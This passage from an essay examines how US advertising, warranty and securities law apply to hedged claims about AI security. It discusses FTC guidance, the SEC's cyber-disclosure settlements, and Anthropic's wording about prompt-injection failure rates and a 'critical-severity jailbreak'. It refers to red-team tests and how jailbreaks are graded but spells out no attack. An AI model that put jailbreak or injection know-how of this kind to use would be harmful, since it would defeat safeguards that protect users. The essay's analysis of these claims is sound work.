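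When a box limited the claim in plain English, the share of people in the Bristol experiment who personally believed that all or almost all users would save about 47% fell from 26.3% to 13.0%. But 46.1% still took the advertisement to promise that saving to at least half of users. The FTC staff treat a disclosure as insufficient if it leaves a significant minority of readers misled, and they advise the seller to change the claim or drop it. Bristol's seller could have changed the claim by putting the 25% in the headline.

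The FTC's 1983 policy statement notes that buyers may glance only at the headline. If a claim in an announcement is misleading by itself, an accurate sentence deep in a linked document is therefore unlikely to fix it. This should worry AI developers who make a claim in an announcement and leave its limits to a linked system card, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5.

Vendors should also disclose their test conditions. The guidance discusses a weight-loss supplement that was tested in a sound study, but everyone in the study also dieted and exercised. The seller should tell buyers that they will have to do the same. Likewise, a vendor that advertises a result obtained with every safeguard on should state beside the result which settings the customer has to switch on.

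### Contract terms that disclaim warranties

A warranty is a promise about a product that the buyer can enforce in court. Under the sales law of nearly every US state, a seller of goods automatically promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose, but the seller can disclaim this promise with conspicuous wording or by selling "as is". A specific statement, such as "blocks 99% of prompt injections", can create an express warranty, which is harder to disclaim because courts disregard a disclaimer that they cannot reasonably reconcile with the promise.

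A vendor's contract also usually caps damages, and it often includes a clause making it the whole agreement, which can keep a promise on a web page out of the case. The sales law was written for goods, and courts disagree about how far it covers software that a customer uses online. A business whose email agent leaked its bank statements could therefore easily lose a warranty suit even if the advertisement was false. Consumers have somewhat better protection, because under a federal statute a company that gives them a written warranty on a product generally cannot disclaim the implied warranties.

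The FTC is not a party to the vendor's contract with the customer, and competitors and state attorneys general usually aren't either. The FTC's case concerns the advertisement that persuaded the customer to buy, and its 1983 policy statement says that "pro forma statements or disclaimers may not cure" a deceptive message. A seller that makes first contact with a buyer through deception may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. The FTC's health guidance gives the example of a supplement seller whose website falsely implied scientific proof, while its terms and conditions admitted that nobody had done a clinical study. The staff considered that admission useless because it was hidden and contradicted the claim.

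Before signing, a corporate buyer can ask a vendor that advertises a 99% block rate to write that rate into the contract, along with the test that produced it. The vendor may have good reasons to refuse, such as not controlling which model the customer uses, but the buyer should hear them.

### Warning of a risk that has already happened

Public companies must tell investors about their main risks, usually with "could" and "may". In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, allowed shareholders to sue. The court reasoned that a warning that something could happen may mislead investors if the company knows it has already happened.

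The same court went further in 2023. Facebook had warned investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data, when it allegedly knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet hurt its business, but the majority held that the warning could still mislead. Judge Bumatay, who also dissented in the Enigma case, disagreed on this point. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling, so the decision stands. Both rulings only let the shareholders' claims proceed. Other courts have been more lenient. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, an appeal court treated risk warnings as statements about the future and said investors should not infer anything about the present from them.

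In October 2024 the SEC settled with four companies that the SolarWinds hackers had apparently broken into. Two of them, Check Point and Mimecast, sell security products. The agency's announcement, which the blogger Dissent (2024) reproduced in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, describes what each had left out:

| Company | What investors read | What the SEC found it knew | Penalty |
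|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | Two intrusions had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | Hackers had read a "limited number" of emails | They had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | Generic descriptions of intrusions and their risks | Hackers had got into its systems | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | An account of the attack that minimised it | What kind of code the hackers took, and how many encrypted credentials they reached | $990,000 |

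The four companies neither admitted nor denied the findings. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* explains that the SEC accused them of negligence, so it did not have to show intent. The Check Point order is the most demanding. Willkie's *The SEC Settles Enforcement Actions With Four Companies for Cyber Disclosure Failures* (2024) says the SEC had previously objected to warnings that treated real incidents as hypothetical, but in this order it objected to a warning because it was not tailored to the company.

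Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, they pointed out that the judge in the SolarWinds case had already rejected the SEC's theory about updating risk warnings, after finding that SolarWinds' warning had told investors enough about the dangers. The SEC has since dropped that case, so it may not bring more cases like these soon. Shareholders can still rely on the Alphabet and Facebook rulings in the western states, where many AI companies have their headquarters.

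These cases were decided under laws that protect investors, and they don't settle what an AI vendor must tell customers. But they depend on how people understand the word "could", and customers probably understand it much as investors do. If planted text has already made a vendor's agent send customers' files to strangers, the warning "prompt injection could expose your data" leaves customers with the false belief that this hasn't happened yet. The FTC can treat that as a deceptive omission.

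The right wording is less clear when attacks have succeeded only in the vendor's own tests. "Could" is accurate in the sense that no customer has been harmed. But if testers got through in most of the scenarios they tried, a reader who sees only "could" will think the risk is much more remote than the vendor does. The vendor can solve this by adding the test result.

### "No browser agent is immune"

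Anthropic opens *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, the announcement of its improved browser extension, by claiming that Opus 4.5 "sets a new standard in robustness to prompt injections". Further down, the company writes that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection".

The second statement would be a poor hedge by itself. It is equally true of an agent that fails half the time and one that fails once in a thousand attempts, so it gives a buyer no information about this product. It also implies that every competitor has the same problem, which makes the weakness seem unavoidable.

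The passage is useful because it gives a failure rate beside the hedge and includes Anthropic's description of the test. A reader of the whole passage learns that the product fails, roughly how often it failed in a demanding test, and that its maker considers this rate a real risk. The hedge qualifies the headline without contradicting it, since a product can set a new standard and still fail sometimes.

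The passage has two weaknesses. The system card puts the rate at 1.4%, so the rounding apparently left out more than a quarter of the failures. Also, many users of the extension will never read a post about its security. Users need to learn about the remaining risk when they give the extension access to their accounts.

Saying "no system is immune" also does not reduce the evidence Anthropic needs for the claim it qualifies. "Sets a new standard" is arguably puffery on its own, but this post has a chart comparing the new extension with earlier versions. A reader could reasonably take the phrase as a factual claim that the extension has improved, which the chart supports, or that it does better than other companies' models, for which Anthropic needs the separate benchmark in its system card.

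### "We have not found evidence of"

In the cybersecurity part of its summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic writes, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." This describes the result of a search, and its value depends on how likely the search was to find such a jailbreak if one existed. Many readers will take it to mean that none exists.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a critical jailbreak exists. If the testers had a 90% chance of finding it, an empty search should lower the buyer's estimate to about 9%. If they had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. The vendor could truthfully say "we found no critical jailbreaks" in both cases. It could also say so if nobody had looked, and then the estimate should stay at 50%.

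Anthropic does look for jailbreaks. It commissioned the outside tests of Opus 5 and runs a programme through which researchers can report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. But a reader can't tell from the Opus 5.5 sentence who searched, for how long, or what they found at lower grades. In the same paragraph, Anthropic says it is temporarily blocking a wider range of requests as a margin against jailbreaks. This is sensible, and it suggests that the company does not treat the empty search as conclusive.

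The sentence depends just as much on the word "critical". Anthropic presumably means the top grade of its own draft scale, though it concedes that the industry has no agreed way to describe severity. The draft covers only cybersecurity, so the sentence is no reassurance about, say, help with biological weapons. The scale also scores how easily attackers can find a jailbreak, from zero if a trusted researcher reports it and keeps it confidential to the maximum if it is on a public forum. A jailbreak found in private will therefore usually be rated less severe than it would be after a leak.

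Rating a jailbreak as less severe while its technique is secret is a reasonable way to decide which problem to fix first, since a secret technique is a smaller danger today. But it doesn't do enough to reassure customers, who also want to know what will happen if the secret gets out. The vendor should therefore also state how hard people searched and what they found at every severity grade. Buyers would learn far more from "Outside testers spent 300 hours and found two jailbreaks, which we graded medium and high" than from "no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", even though the first statement sounds worse.

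### Whether strict rules teach sellers to say less

If regulators scrutinize every careful sentence, sellers may stop writing them. US securities law already encourages silence to some extent. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that shareholders cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, though they can sue over half-truths. The Court compared pure silence to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child saying only that he had dessert.

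The SEC's four settlements did little to counter this, because a company lawyer comparing the penalties would see no discount for being partly candid. Avaya and Mimecast had told investors that hackers had got in, yet they paid almost exactly what Check Point paid for a generic warning. Unisys paid four times as much, but the SEC also charged it with poor internal controls over its disclosures.

According to Perkins Coie, Peirce and Uyeda feared the opposite reaction, that companies would fill their incident reports with immaterial details or report incidents that did not matter. Both reactions are plausible. A nervous company might avoid making claims in its advertising while disclosing everything in its legal filings, and a buyer would learn little from either.

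Strict enforcement could discourage vendors from disclosing how their AI systems perform under attack. This is a serious concern because disclosure is still mostly voluntary, and Anthropic's published failure rates have led to some alarming headlines. But it justifies leniency only towards hedged claims that contain information. If a vendor publishes a 1.4% failure rate and describes the test, buyers can check the claim, and a regulator should be slow to punish the vendor for miscounting two cases. Buyers would lose very little if strict enforcement removed "helps prevent" from every product page, because the phrase gives them nothing comparable to check.

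A company that sells a filter cannot avoid all responsibility by advertising nothing, because selling the filter implies that it works. Regulators can also make silence less attractive by requiring companies to publish their test results, as the European Union will for high-risk systems.
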